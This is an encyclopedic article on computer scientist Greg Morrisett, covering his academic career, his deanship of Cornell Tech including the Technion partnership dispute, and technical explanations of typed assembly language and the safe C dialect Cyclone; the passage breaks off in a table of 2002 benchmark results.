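# Greg Morrisett: career and research, from typed assembly language to dean of Cornell Tech

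## Career, offices and honors

Greg Morrisett (in full, John Gregory Morrisett) is an American computer scientist and the dean and vice provost of Cornell Tech, Cornell University's graduate campus in New York City. He studies programming languages, particularly languages and tools that rule out whole classes of software error before a program runs. He is best known for typed assembly language and for Cyclone, a safe dialect of C. He later worked on software with machine-checked proofs of correctness. He taught at Cornell and Harvard for nearly two decades and has been a dean since 2015.

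Most of Morrisett's research starts from the fact that C and C++, which programmers use to write operating systems, browsers and network software, do not stop a program from corrupting its own memory. Grossman's slides *Cyclone*, about the language he and Morrisett worked on together, include a one-line example, `p[i] = v`. This stores the value v in the slot i places after the memory address p. Nothing checks that the slot exists. If p is the start of a list of ten numbers and i is 5,000, v overwrites whatever is there, which may be another variable or the record of which instruction should run next. An attacker who can choose i and v can often take control of the program.

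In his slides *Cyclone* (2005), Morrisett called C "a terrible language". He complained that programmers have to get around its type system even to create and initialize an object, that its libraries leave callers to check for errors and track array sizes, and that managing memory by hand leads to leaks and corrupted data. He also conceded that almost every critical system is written in C, because it runs on many kinds of processor and gives programmers close control over how data is laid out in memory. Much of his work tries to make low-level code safe while keeping it low-level, since telling everyone to use another language was not much of an answer.

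### Types, safety and verification

A *type* labels a piece of data as a certain kind of value, such as a whole number, a piece of text, or the address of a whole number, and so determines which operations are allowed on it. A type checker examines a program before it runs and rejects it if, for example, it multiplies a number by a piece of text. *Type safety* is the guarantee that a program that passes the checker never applies an operation to the wrong kind of data. C has types but not type safety, because a programmer can relabel a number as an address and the checker will accept it.

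*Memory safety* is the guarantee that a program reads and writes only memory that it was given and that is still in use. The stray write above violates it, as does using a block of memory after returning it to the system. The two guarantees tend to fail together. A write past the end of a list can replace an address with an arbitrary number, and the next operation that follows that address then works on the wrong kind of data, even if the program passed the type checker.

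A *compiler* is a program that translates source code, the text a programmer writes, into the instructions a processor runs. Ordinary compilers check the types in the source code and then discard them, so anyone who runs the resulting instructions has to trust both the compiler and the person who used it.

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program or design meets a written specification. Such a proof covers every input, rather than the sample a test tries, but it is only as good as the specification. Type checking is a related technique that runs automatically and takes little effort, but it establishes only one modest property of each program that passes. Proving that a program does exactly what it should takes far more human labor. Morrisett's research moved over time from types towards full proofs.

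### Richmond, Carnegie Mellon, Cornell and Harvard

Morrisett received a bachelor's degree in mathematics and computer science from the University of Richmond in 1989. Arthur Charlesworth, a professor there, drew him into research in his first year. Thirty years later, Morrisett told the university's alumni magazine that this mentorship had put him on the path to a good graduate school. He earned a master's degree in 1991 and a doctorate in 1995, both from Carnegie Mellon University. Robert Harper and Jeannette Wing supervised his thesis, *Compiling with Types*, on compilers that keep type information.

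Cornell hired Morrisett as an assistant professor in 1996 and gave him tenure in 2002, according to his speaker biography in ACM SIGAda's *Greg Morrisett* (2012). Typed assembly language and Cyclone date from these years. He spent a 2003–04 sabbatical at Microsoft's European research laboratory, then moved to Harvard, where he held the Allen B. Cutting chair in computer science from 2004 to 2015.

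Morrisett began his administrative career at Harvard, where he was an associate dean from 2007 to 2010. He was responsible for computer science and engineering according to ACM SIGAda, and for computer science and electrical engineering according to INSAIT's conference biography, *Prof. Greg Morrisett*. From 2012 to 2014 he directed the Center for Research on Computation and Society, which brings computer scientists together with economists, lawyers, psychologists and ethicists. His research at Harvard turned to machine-checked proofs about real software. According to *Greg Morrisett elected 2013 ACM fellow* (2013), a news item from Harvard's engineering school, many of the graduate students who worked on his earlier language projects had gone on to academic careers at leading departments.

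### Dean of Computing and Information Science, 2015 to 2019

Morrisett returned to Cornell in 2015 as dean of Computing and Information Science, in Ithaca, New York. Cornell had set up the unit in 1999 to give computing a higher standing than a single department, and it held the departments of computer science, information science and statistical science. David Gries, a Cornell computer scientist, described it in 2015 as essentially "a college without students". It had professors but admitted no undergraduates of its own; students came to it through the colleges of engineering, arts and sciences, and agriculture.

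The main structural changes of his term came at its end. In 2019 Cornell turned the statistics department into a Department of Statistics and Data Science, which the unit shares with the agriculture college and the school of industrial and labor relations. That year the unit and the agriculture college also established a Department of Computational Biology. Both changes extended the founding idea that computing belongs to the whole university. Enrollment was also rising steeply, and by the early 2020s Cornell was planning a new building to accommodate a sixfold increase over ten years. It is hard to say how much of this growth was due to Morrisett, since demand for computing courses was rising all over the United States. Some biographies call him the dean of a college, which is slightly wrong. The unit became a college only in December 2020, under his successor Kavita Bala, after a gift of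 more than $100 million from Ann Bowers, a former Intel and Apple executive.

### Dean of Cornell Tech, since 2019

Cornell Tech is a graduate-only campus that offers master's degrees and doctorates in computing and engineering, along with programs in business, law and design. It puts unusual emphasis on starting companies. The campus came out of a competition that Mayor Michael Bloomberg launched in 2010 to bring a new school of applied science to New York City. The city chose a joint proposal by Cornell and the Technion, Israel's institute of technology in Haifa, from seven proposals (Matheson, 2019, *Dan Huttenlocher named inaugural dean of MIT Schwarzman College of Computing*). It supplied land on Roosevelt Island, in the East River, and about $100 million. Cornell Tech opened in 2012 in borrowed space in Google's Manhattan offices, and the island campus opened in September 2017 with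 three buildings, some 30 professors and 300 students.

The founding dean of Cornell Tech was Dan Huttenlocher, who had earlier held the Ithaca deanship as well. In February 2019 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced that he would leave to run its new college of computing. Cornell named Morrisett to succeed him on June 7, 2019, and the Computing Research Association (CRA) reported that the appointment took effect on August 1. Some accounts give the announcement date as the start of his deanship. The appointment was for five years, according to University of Richmond Magazine's *Tech should serve us, not vice versa*. Morrisett still held the post in late 2026, so he is presumably well into a second term.

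As dean of Cornell Tech, Morrisett is responsible for the whole campus. According to his QS speaker biography, *Greg Morrisett*, he oversees the quality and direction of degrees and research, faculty recruitment, the startup programs, and relations with companies, nonprofits, government agencies and early investors.

The campus has grown considerably under him, though most of the figures come from Cornell Tech itself or from biographies that appear to use its figures. The Richmond magazine put enrollment at 350 soon after he started. According to ScholarLink's *Dr. Greg Morrisett*, a biography on an academic profile site, the student body and full-time faculty have both more than doubled since 2019, which would mean over 700 students. Cornell's original plan was for 2,000 students and 200 professors once the campus is complete, in 2037. The same biography says the campus had received more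 than $1 billion in gifts by 2024 and contributes over $768 million a year to the city's economy, but it doesn't explain how the second figure was calculated. Much of the gift money predates Morrisett. Four donations from before 2019 total $633 million, the largest being $350 million from the foundation Atlantic Philanthropies.

A conference center and a hotel opened in 2021, bringing the campus to five buildings. The hotel shut abruptly in November 2025 after its operator defaulted on loans. The mortgage lender sued, and Cornell brought in a new operator in October 2026.

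In 2026 Cornell Tech also finished a year-long renovation of nearly 60,000 square feet in its Tata Innovation Center, which it shares with companies. The PR Net's *Cornell Tech Celebrates Official Opening of New Spaces* (2026) lists laboratories for electrical engineering, mobile computing and health technology, a center where law students advise startups, and a home for a new two-year master's degree in design technology. At the opening Morrisett said that collaboration across disciplines "defines us as the AI campus of New York City". Cornell Tech uses that phrase as a slogan, though much of the renovated space belongs to Cornell's architecture college. Cornell Tech's AI research includes machine-learning systems that predict how a disease will progress and help doctors with diagnosis, particularly in cardiology, radiology and emergency care. Another project, which the city council backed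 with $250,000 in August 2026, combines aerial images, the city's register of trees and climate forecasts to work out where new trees would best protect poorer neighborhoods from extreme heat.

In the 2019 announcement that CRA quoted, Morrisett said students should learn "to think in an ethically robust fashion" and develop technology to move society forward, not for its own sake. He also wanted the city's technology industry to be inclusive and to avoid some of the problems that had appeared as technology became more central to people's lives. He told University of Richmond Magazine that making technology serve people takes some grounding in philosophy, ethics, sociology and psychology, which a liberal arts education like his own supplies. The campus's mix of law, design and business fits these stated aims, but Huttenlocher had built that mix before Morrisett arrived.

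### The dispute over the Technion

Cornell and the Technion jointly run the Jacobs Technion-Cornell Institute, a part of Cornell Tech that awards degrees from both universities. Before the campus was built, The Nation's *Cornell NYC Tech’s Alarming Ties to the Israeli Occupation* reported on New Yorkers who objected to the Technion's role because they believed its research helps sustain Israel's occupation of Palestinian land. During the 2025 mayoral election, a spokesperson for Zohran Mamdani, who went on to win, said he would reassess the partnership. According to Globes' *Technion responds to New York mayor's threats*, the reason was that an institution whose technologies serve the Israeli army should not benefit from city money. Mamdani later backed away from this position.

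In March 2026 Cornell's Student Assembly took up Resolution 61, which called for ending the partnership with the Technion while keeping Cornell Tech. Its sponsors wrote that ties to any university that helps to produce weapons, military technology or "infrastructure of apartheid" conflict with Cornell's mission and values. They also asked Cornell to divest from the joint programs and be more open about how it vets foreign partners. Public comment lasted over an hour, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Students Pack Assembly Meeting to Debate Resolutions on Cornell Tech Partnership* (2026). Adriana Vink, a student leader who supported the resolution, said the issue was whether the university should use its power to "prop up more crimes". Hannah DeFelice, a graduate student, replied that the people most affected study at Cornell Tech and have no vote in the undergraduate assembly. A week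 later another student, Jeffrey Lederman, objected to cutting academic ties over "a political litmus test". The assembly passed the resolution 17 to 5 on March 12, according to the Sun's *Resolutions Pass on the Invitation of Alleged War Criminals, Cornell-Technion Partnership* (2026).

Morrisett defended the partnership that month in an opinion article in The Cornell Daily Sun, *The Jacobs Technion-Cornell Institute* (2026). "Without the Technion, there would be no Cornell Tech," he wrote, because the two universities had bid for the campus together. He added that neither university has a financial obligation to the other, and that private gifts and competitive grants from American government agencies fund the institute's research. Most of the article describes results. He wrote that Cornell Tech had educated more than 2,700 students, and that the institute's program for researchers who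 want to found companies had produced 128 startups and over 700 jobs, with 94% of the companies still in New York. He did not name the resolution or its sponsors, or discuss military research, which was their main complaint. His point about the joint bid shows what Cornell owes the Technion, but it does not address the sponsors' claim that the campus could now carry on alone.

Cornell's president, Michael Kotlikoff, addressed that claim when he rejected the resolution the following week. In his letter, quoted in Jewish Insider's *Cornell president rejects ‘deeply disturbing’ student resolution to sever partnership with Technion* (2026), he wrote that Cornell Tech is a joint effort of Cornell, the Technion and the city, and that no one partner can end it and claim the campus. If he is right about the legal position, the resolution asked for something Cornell could not do by itself. He also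 accused the assembly of political bias for singling out one of Cornell's 159 active agreements with institutions in 59 countries and regions, when many of those institutions do research with military uses. This complaint about consistency is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection to weapons research, and a critic could reply that Cornell should examine the other agreements too. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Student Assembly Funding Resolution Stalls, Kotlikoff Rejects Two Resolutions* (2026) reported that under the assembly's charter a presidential rejection ends the matter.

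City funding has continued. The $250,000 for the tree project went to a research group inside the Jacobs Institute, and Tachles' *Cornell-Projekt finanziert trotz Technion-Verbindung* (2026) interpreted the grant as a sign that the city still supports the partnership. However, the council's speaker and other members, not the mayor, approved the grant.

### Honors and professional service

Morrisett's early honors include a CAREER award from the National Science Foundation, a Sloan fellowship, an IBM faculty fellowship and the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers, which he received at the White House in 2000. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computing, elected him a fellow in 2013 for mathematical methods that help implement practical programming languages efficiently and verify them. The University of Richmond gave him an honorary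 doctorate in 2023, according to ScholarLink.

Two of Morrisett's papers won the annual award that SIGPLAN, the ACM's programming-languages group, gives to the most influential paper from a conference held ten years earlier. The 1996 paper on TIL, a compiler he helped build at Carnegie Mellon, won in 2006, and the 1998 paper on typed assembly language won in 2008. Because the judges could consider a decade of later work, these awards are better evidence of influence than the fellowships he won at the start of his career.

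He was chief editor of the *Journal of Functional Programming* and an associate editor of three other journals, including the *Journal of the ACM*. INSAIT also lists him as co-editor of the section of *Communications of the ACM* that presents notable research to a wider readership. He sat on SIGPLAN's executive committee and, according to ScholarLink, on the committee that chooses winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

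Morrisett served on the information science study group of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on the NSF's advisory council for computing, and on a National Academy study of how software is produced. He advised Microsoft Research, Microsoft's program on trustworthy computing, and Fortify, a software security company. He also served on the advisory board of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany.

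Morrisett joined the board of the Computing Research Association (CRA) in 2012, after the software engineer David Notkin emailed him to suggest that he run, and later became its secretary. He helped organize CRA's 2014 conference, sat on its finance committee and took part in its visits to Congress. When CRA asked why he ran, he said he had long worried about support for academic research and thought it important that policymakers in Washington "see the value of federal investment in computing research".

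## Compilers that keep types, and typed assembly language

Ordinary compilers discard types, so the machine code they produce contains no evidence that the source program passed a type check. During the 1990s, Morrisett worked on compilers that kept types through progressively more stages of translation. Typed assembly language (TAL) extended this to the instructions themselves, giving them types that a recipient could check without knowing who produced the code.

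### The thesis and the TIL compiler

This work began as an attempt to make programs faster. ML, the language family Morrisett worked on at Carnegie Mellon, lets a programmer write one function that works on data of any type. A function that reverses a list, for example, works on lists of whole numbers and on lists of text. The compiler therefore has to produce machine code for the function without knowing how large the list's elements are. ML compilers of the time usually made every value the same size. A floating-point number was too big, so the program stored it in a separate block of memory and passed its address around. The compilers also reserved one bit of each whole number as a tag, so that the garbage collector, which finds and recycles unused memory, could tell whole numbers from addresses.

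*Compiling Polymorphism Using Intensional Type Analysis* (Harper and Morrisett, 1994) proposed letting a program check types while it runs. Code that handles an array can look up the type of the elements and choose the right instructions, so an array of floating-point numbers can hold the numbers themselves side by side. Morrisett's 1995 thesis, *Compiling with Types*, developed this idea, and the TIL compiler put it into practice. TIL is short for "typed intermediate languages", the successive forms a program takes between source code and machine code.

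The compiler described in *TIL* (Tarditi, Stone and colleagues, 1996) also had a garbage collector that needs no tags, because it uses type information to find the addresses. Looking up types at run time adds overhead, but an optimizer can often work out the type in advance and delete the lookup. In a retrospective, also cited as *TIL*, Tarditi, Morrisett and colleagues (2004) recalled that existing compilers already did the standard optimizations for functional languages well but neglected the type information in the source. Programs compiled with TIL generally ran faster and used less memory than those compiled with Standard ML of New Jersey, then the most widely used ML compiler.

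Keeping types also helped the compiler's developers, who could run a type checker on the program after each stage of translation. If the check failed, they knew the compiler had a bug. But TIL kept types through only about 80% of compilation, according to *Stack-Based Typed Assembly Language* (Morrisett, Crary and colleagues, 2003). The last 20% included intricate jobs such as deciding which values go in which processor registers. Without types in those stages, the user of a TIL program still had to trust the compiler.

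### From a functional language to assembly

Morrisett, David Walker, Karl Crary and Neal Glew closed the gap at Cornell with typed assembly language (TAL), which they presented in 1998. They wanted to check the instructions the processor runs. Java already had a checkable low-level form, its bytecode, but its designers had built it around Java's own objects and methods, which made it a poor target for languages like ML. A second compiler also has to turn bytecode into machine code after the check, and a bug in that compiler can make a checked program unsafe.

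They started from System F, a small functional language that researchers use as a model of ML. Perconti's *From System F to Typed Assembly Language*, lecture notes on the 1999 journal version, divides the translation into five passes. A function that adds a number n from the surrounding program to its argument x can illustrate what happens to the types. In System F its type is `int → int`, which means that it takes a whole number and returns one.

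**Making control flow explicit.** A processor has no built-in notion of a function returning a value. It only jumps from one instruction to another. The first pass therefore gives every function an extra argument, called a continuation, which stands for the rest of the program. Instead of returning its result, the function hands it to the continuation. The type becomes

`(int, (int) → void) → void`

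where `void` marks a function that never returns. The pass also breaks up nested arithmetic. To compute (2 + 3) − (7 × 5), the program has to name the sum, then the product, then the difference, much as assembly code does.

**Closure conversion.** The function still uses n, which is not among its arguments, and a block of assembly code can't refer to a variable in some other block. The second pass packages the code with a record of the outside values it needs, called its environment. The pair is a closure. The difficulty is its type. Two functions from `int` to `int` may need quite different environments, yet a program has to be able to use either one in the same place. The solution hides the environment's type:

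`∃β. ⟨(int, K, β) → void, β⟩`

This is the type of a pair containing an environment of some type β and code that requires an environment of exactly that type. K is the type of the continuation, which is now a closure too. β is hidden from the caller, so the caller can only pass the environment to the code that came with it. Morrisett had helped develop this typed form of closure conversion at Carnegie Mellon, before TAL.

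Functions no longer depend on the code around them, so the third pass, hoisting, moves them all to the top level of the program, where each becomes a labeled block. Their types stay the same.

**Explicit allocation.** A high-level language creates a pair such as ⟨3, 4⟩ in one step. An assembly program has to reserve memory and then fill it one slot at a time, and it must not read a slot before filling it. The fourth pass adds a flag to the type of each slot, 0 for empty and 1 for filled. The new pair starts as `⟨int⁰, int⁰⟩`, then becomes `⟨int¹, int⁰⟩` after the first store and `⟨int¹, int¹⟩` after the second. The type checker allows the program to read only slots flagged 1.

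**Code generation.** The last pass replaces variables with registers, the processor's small set of storage slots. The list of argument types becomes a list of registers and their types, so the code in the example has the type `{r1: int, r2: K, r3: β}`. The code passes its result to the continuation in r2.

One can prove that each pass turns a well-typed program into another well-typed program, and together these proofs cover the whole compiler. A compiler writer can also add optimizations between the passes, provided each one preserves types. In *From system F to Typed Assembly Language*, Morrisett, Walker and colleagues (1998) stressed that TAL puts few limits on optimization. Most types have no effect at run time, so the assembler can drop them after type checking.

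### How the checker works

A TAL machine state has three parts, (H, R, I). H is the heap, or main memory, which maps labels to blocks of code or data. R records the value in each register, and I is the sequence of instructions the machine is about to run. On a real processor a label is a number, but TAL keeps labels and numbers apart. The instruction `jmp 42` therefore has no meaning in TAL, and a machine that reaches it is *stuck*. The type system is meant to rule out programs that can get stuck.

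Each block of code carries a type, a precondition that lists what the registers must contain before any code may jump to the block. The following factorial loop adapts a multiplication loop from Morrisett's later textbook chapter, *Typed Assembly Language*. It starts with n in r1 and a return address in r4, and leaves n! in r2.

```
fact:  {r1: int, r4: {r2: int}}
       mov r2, 1          ; result := 1
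       jmp loop

loop:  {r1: int, r2: int, r4: {r2: int}}
       beq r1, done       ; if n = 0, go to done
       mul r2, r2, r1     ; result := result * n
       sub r1, r1, 1      ; n := n - 1
       jmp loop

done:  {r2: int, r4: {r2: int}}
       jmp r4             ; return to the caller
```

The entry `r4: {r2: int}` means that r4 holds the address of code that requires a whole number in r2. To check `loop`, the checker assumes the precondition and goes through the instructions in order. The branch to `done` is allowed because r2 and r4 have the types `done` requires, and the checker can ignore r1. The multiplication and subtraction take and produce whole numbers, so at `jmp loop` the registers again match the precondition of `loop`. The checker needs to go through the block only once, however many times the loop runs.

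Suppose someone changes the last instruction to `jmp r2`. The checker rejects the program because r2 contains an `int`, and the rule for jumps accepts only the address of code. On an ordinary processor, the altered program would compute 5! and then jump to address 120, whatever was stored there. An attacker who could choose n would have some control over where the program jumped.

### The soundness theorem

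These checks are worth little unless passing them guarantees that the program never gets stuck. Morrisett's chapter proves this for a cut-down TAL in which every block ends in a jump, so that a program never simply stops. Write ⊢ M for "machine state M is well typed". This requires a list Ψ of types for the labels and a list Γ of types for the registers such that

- every block in the heap H has the type that Ψ gives it,
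- every value in R has the type that Γ gives it, and
- the current instructions I require no more than Γ provides.

The theorem is then:

**If ⊢ M, there is a state M′ such that M ⟼ M′ and ⊢ M′.**

The arrow stands for one step of the machine. The theorem combines two claims. *Progress* means that a well-typed state can always take a step, so it isn't stuck. *Preservation* means that the step leads to another well-typed state. Applying the theorem repeatedly shows that a well-typed state can never lead to a stuck one.

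The proof considers each kind of instruction in turn. For `jmp v`, the typing rule guarantees that v has the type of a code address. A short lemma shows that every value of that type is a label in the heap, so the machine can make the jump, which gives progress. The block at that label requires the registers to match Γ. They still do after the jump, because a jump changes no registers, so the new state is well typed. For an addition, the lemma shows that both inputs are numbers, so the machine can add them. The register that receives the sum then has type `int` in both R and Γ.

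The theorem is about an abstract machine. Relying on it for a real processor also means assuming that the abstract machine describes the processor accurately and that the checker implements the rules correctly.

### Stacks, arrays and reused memory

The first TAL had no stack, the region of memory where most programs keep return addresses and temporary values. Because of the continuation pass, a recursive function created a new closure in the heap for every unfinished call. This design is simple but can be slow on some machines. The Pentium Pro, for instance, predicted where a function would return, but this worked only if programs used the standard call and return instructions.

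Morrisett and colleagues added a stack whose type is a list of the types of its contents. Their main device is a variable, ρ, that stands for whatever was already on the stack when a function began. A function that takes a whole number and returns one can have the type

`∀[ρ]. {r1: int, sp: ρ, ra: {r1: int, sp: ρ}}`

where sp is the stack pointer and ra holds the return address. The function has to pass the checker without any assumption about ρ. It therefore can't read or remove the caller's data, and it has to clear away anything it adds before it returns. It can also call itself at any depth, since ρ may stand for a different stack each time. The system still had no general way to pass around addresses of data on the stack, which C programmers do constantly.

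In *TALx86*, Morrisett, Crary and colleagues applied these ideas to the real instructions of Intel processors. They built a checker, an assembler and a compiler for Popcorn, a safe language based on C and the forerunner of Cyclone. They also wrote a compiler for a small part of Scheme, which checks types only at run time, to show that TALx86 wasn't tied to Popcorn.

Arrays were the most complicated feature. An array's length is often unknown until the program runs, and using an index outside the array would break memory safety. TALx86 put the length in the array's type, as a variable s if the number was unknown, and had a special type for "the whole number equal to s". To read an element, a program had to supply a length of that special type, which guaranteed that the length was correct. The read operation then compared the index with the length and ended the program if the index was out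 of range. Because this test was part of the read operation, an optimizer couldn't remove it even where it was plainly unnecessary. Xi and Harper's *A Dependently Typed Assembly Language* (2001) used richer types to eliminate such tests.

Reusing memory was harder, because two registers can hold the same address. Suppose r1 and r2 both point to a memory slot that contains the address of some code. The program stores 0 through r1, loads the slot through r2 and jumps to what it loaded. If the checker updates only the type of r1, it will let the program jump to 0. TALx86 avoids this by never letting an initialized slot change its type. As a result, a program can't free heap memory itself, and a garbage collector has to do it. The checker also rejects some harmless programs, such as one that fills a slot through one register and reads it through another that still has the old "empty" type. Morrisett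 and colleagues preferred these limits to a more complicated type system. In his later chapter, Morrisett called systems that track shared addresses "technically daunting". Cyclone could not avoid the issue so easily, because it had to let C programmers manage their own memory.

Type annotations can take up more space than the code. TALx86 therefore let programmers and compilers abbreviate common types and leave out the annotations on labels that a program reaches only by jumping forward. The checker rechecked the block of code at such a label for each jump to it.

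### Comparison with proof-carrying code

Peter Lee, who also worked on TIL, and George Necula developed a more general approach to the same problem at Carnegie Mellon, called proof-carrying code. The sender supplies machine code along with a formal proof that it meets some safety policy. The recipient runs a small program that checks the proof, and so doesn't need to trust the sender or the compiler. Finding the proof, which is the sender's job, is far harder than checking it.

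In principle, the policy can be anything the logic can express, whereas TAL can express only what its type system covers. But somebody has to find the proof, and no program can do this automatically for every piece of code and every interesting policy. TAL gets its proof with little extra work. Morrisett observes that programmers who use a typed language are already doing a kind of theorem proving when they revise their source until it passes the type checker. The compiler then only has to carry the result down to the machine code. The 1998 paper therefore presented TAL as an automatic way to produce proof-carrying code, and TAL is probably best seen as a special case that is less general but more convenient.

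Both approaches still require some trust. With TAL, the trusted computing base (the parts that must be correct for the guarantee to hold) includes the type checker, the assembler and the argument that the type system is sound. TALx86 adds its garbage collector and a small library for tasks such as input and output. With proof-carrying code, the recipient trusts the proof checker and the rules the proof may use, and early systems had many such rules about low-level types. In 2000, Andrew Appel and Amy Felty proposed a stricter version called foundational proof-carrying code, in which the sender must also prove the rules themselves, so the recipient has to trust only the proof checker and the description of the processor.

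### Safe programs that give wrong answers

A program that passes TAL's checker is safe, but it can still be wrong. If the factorial program began with `mov r2, 0`, it would return 0 for every n, and the checker would accept it. The checker would also accept the original program with a negative n, even though the loop would count down forever on TAL's idealized machine. Morrisett and colleagues made the same point about a function that adds up the first n numbers. It would still pass the checker without the instruction that puts the sum where the caller reads it.

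The objection is correct, so TAL can't be used to show that software does its job. Type safety still matters because other protections depend on it. An operating system might check a program's permissions before reading a file for it, but a program that can jump to any address can skip the check. TAL prevents such jumps, so the system's rules hold even against hostile code. It doesn't help if the rules are bad, or if a program misuses access it legitimately has.

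### Later compilers

The design in the 1998 paper is still usable as a template. The repository *tal*, by sweirich, implements all of the paper's passes. Other researchers have tried to prove more about each pass than type preservation. Perconti and Amal Ahmed, for example, proved a compiler correct even when its output is combined with arbitrary code in the target language.

Jamner, Kammer and colleagues (2025) objected in *Pyrosome* that Perconti and Ahmed's theorem builds in every language the compiler uses, which makes it hard to add a feature later. They designed their own framework for compilers that grow and wrote it in Coq (renamed Rocq in 2025), a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof by machine. To test it, they built a compiler for a very small functional language and then added numbers, recursive functions, memory that programs can change and finally the polymorphism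 of System F, reusing the earlier proofs each time. Like TAL's compiler, theirs makes control flow explicit and then performs closure conversion. They proved that each pass preserves types and that programs that are equal by the source language's rules remain equal after translation. TAL's type checker could never confirm the second property. Their compiler stops well short of assembly code, however, and they describe Pyrosome as a foundational study on a small research language.

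## Cyclone, a safe dialect of C

Typed assembly language helps only when the source program is written in a type-safe language, and most system programmers used C. So Morrisett's group at Cornell and Trevor Jim at AT&T Labs built Cyclone, a version of C with Java's safety guarantee. It grew out of Popcorn, the small language they had used to test TALx86. Popcorn looked like C but differed enough that C programs were hard to convert, and they doubted that anyone else would adopt it.

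By the time the main papers on Cyclone appeared in June 2002, Morrisett and his co-authors had spent two years on the language and had written or converted about 110,000 lines of code. They had a draft of one paper by November 20, 2001. Grossman, Morrisett and colleagues' *Formal Type Soundness for Cyclone's Region System* (2001), which proves that the memory rules work, dates from the same month.

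### The case for changing C

Morrisett explained in *The Engineering Challenges of Trustworthy Computing*, the abstract of a 2007 lecture, why he thought Java, already available to programmers who wanted safety, was not enough. Java takes too much time and memory for many jobs, and nobody wants to pay to rewrite the 50 million lines of Windows. Java's own run-time system also contains over half a million lines of C, and its type system gives only a fairly weak guarantee. This last complaint also applies to Cyclone and helps explain why he later turned to full proofs.

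In *PECASE*, the final report on the Air Force grant that accompanied his Presidential Early Career Award, Morrisett (2007) wrote that system programmers also need direct access to memory and devices and must be able to predict how much time and space a program will use. For example, a driver may have to lay out a record exactly as a device requires. Java hides such details, and its garbage collector determines when memory is freed.

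Morrisett and his co-authors argued that C's design invites mistakes, even from careful programmers. Programmers routinely step a pointer through an array until it is just past the end, which the C standard allows, so being off by one can corrupt memory. In the Harvard Gazette's *The search for computer security* (2004), Morrisett cited a rule of thumb of one bug per 100 to 1,000 lines. For Windows that would mean 50,000 to 500,000 bugs, though a type checker would catch only some of them. "We can't rely on humans to find the bugs," he said. In 2010 he told The Silver Bullet Security Podcast that choosing a good language matters more than reviewing code. Cyclone was meant to let C programmers move to a safer language without completely rewriting their code.

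### Checks on pointers and data

Cyclone's compiler analyzes each program and accepts the operations it can show to be safe. For the others, it either inserts a run-time check or rejects the program. It rejects some safe programs, since no analysis can separate safe from unsafe code perfectly. The programmer then has to rewrite the code or add an annotation.

A C pointer is a variable that holds a memory address, or NULL if it points to nothing. Following a NULL pointer usually crashes the program. Cyclone checks for NULL when a program follows an ordinary pointer, such as an `int *`. To avoid repeating the check, a programmer can write `int @`, the type of a pointer that is never NULL. A function that takes an `@` pointer doesn't need to check it, because Cyclone checks any value that might be NULL when the function is called.

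Preventing the stray write `p[i] = v` requires more information, because an address alone doesn't show where an array ends. Cyclone forbids arithmetic on `*` and `@` pointers and offers a third kind, `int ?`, called a *fat pointer*, which holds the start of the array, the end and the current position. The program checks `i` against these bounds and stops if it is out of range, instead of overwriting other data. A fat pointer takes three times the space of an ordinary one, and each check takes time, but a programmer can usually convert a C pointer by changing `*` to `?`.

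An unset pointer contains whatever was previously in its memory location. Code that set a pointer in one branch of a `switch` statement and used it in another crashed the Palm Pilot of one of Cyclone's designers. Cyclone rejects a program if any path through a function might use a pointer before setting it. This check adds no run-time overhead, but it sometimes forces programmers to set a pointer earlier than necessary. Cyclone allows uninitialized numbers, which can produce wrong answers but not unsafe memory accesses.

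C's printing function, `printf`, takes text followed by any number of values. Codes in the text determine how it treats the values, and the code `%n` makes it write a number to a memory address. C doesn't check that the values match the codes. If a program passes text from a user straight to `printf`, an attacker can include `%n` and overwrite memory. Cyclone prevents this with *tagged unions*, types whose values carry a label for the kind of data they contain. The compiler adds the labels automatically, so calls to `printf` look the same as in C, and `printf` checks each label before using the value. This requires some extra space and a test for each value.

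### Regions

The hardest problem was the dangling pointer, which holds the address of memory that the program has already released. This C function creates one:

```
int *new_counter() {
    int n = 0;
    int *p = &n;
    return p;
}
```

`&n` is the address of `n`. C releases a local variable's memory when its function returns, so the caller gets the address of memory that a later function will probably reuse. Adding one to the counter could then corrupt that function's data. The C compiler gcc warned about functions that returned `&n` directly, but Morrisett and his co-authors showed that it missed the error when the address was first stored in a second variable, as it is here.

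Cyclone puts every piece of data in a *region*, a block of memory whose contents the program frees together. A function's local variables occupy one region and the heap is another. Each pointer type includes the name of a region, for which Grossman, Morrisett and colleagues (2002), in *Region-Based Memory Management in Cyclone*, used the letter ρ. Call the region of the local variables ρL and the heap ρH. The checker then proceeds as follows:

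1. The variable n is in ρL, so `&n` has the type `int*ρL`.
2. The programmer gave no region for p, so the compiler infers `int*ρL` from the assignment.
3. The return type has no region either. The default for return types is the heap, so the function must return an `int*ρH`.
4. The function returns p, whose type is `int*ρL`. The types don't match, and the compiler rejects the program.

Declaring the return type as `int*ρL` wouldn't help, because the name ρL exists only inside the function. Cyclone does accept a heap pointer where it expects a pointer to a local region, which is safe because the heap outlives every other region.

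Most functions should work on data in any region. Cyclone allows this with *region polymorphism*, in which a region name in a function's type stands for whatever region the caller uses. A function that returns a pointer to the larger of two numbers can have the type

`int*ρ larger<ρ>(int*ρ a, int*ρ b)`

The repeated ρ means the result is in the same region as the arguments. If `new_counter` returned `larger(&n, &n)`, the compiler would still reject it, because the result would have the type `int*ρL`. The compiler needs only the type of `larger` to determine this, so it can check each function separately.

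Writing a region on every pointer would be tedious, so Cyclone infers regions for local variables, gives each pointer argument a fresh region name, and otherwise assumes the heap. With these defaults, a function that adds one to a counter needs no annotations. For `larger`, the defaults would put the two arguments in unrelated regions and the result in the heap, so the programmer has to write ρ. Some advanced features can hide a pointer's region, which makes scope alone insufficient for safety, so the checker also tracks which regions are still in use at each point.

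Programmers can also create a region for a block of code, put any amount of data in it and have the program free it all when the block ends. The program doesn't need to check regions at run time when it follows a pointer, but data may stay in memory long after its last use. In 2002 these regions were the only way to free heap data by hand. C's `free` function did nothing in Cyclone, because Cyclone's designers had no way to guarantee that programs would use it correctly. Programmers could instead use an optional garbage collector.

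### The 2002 tests

To test the language, Morrisett and his co-authors converted 12 C programs with 18,627 lines in total. They changed 1,452 lines, or 8%, and nearly a third of those changes just replaced `*` with `?`. Regions were a small part of the work. Grossman and colleagues counted 124 region annotations, 71 of them in one program, grobner. The six largest programs gave these results:

| Program | Lines of C | Lines changed | Running time (C = 1) |
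|---|---|---|---|
| cfrac (factors whole numbers) | 4,218 | 3% | 2.42 |
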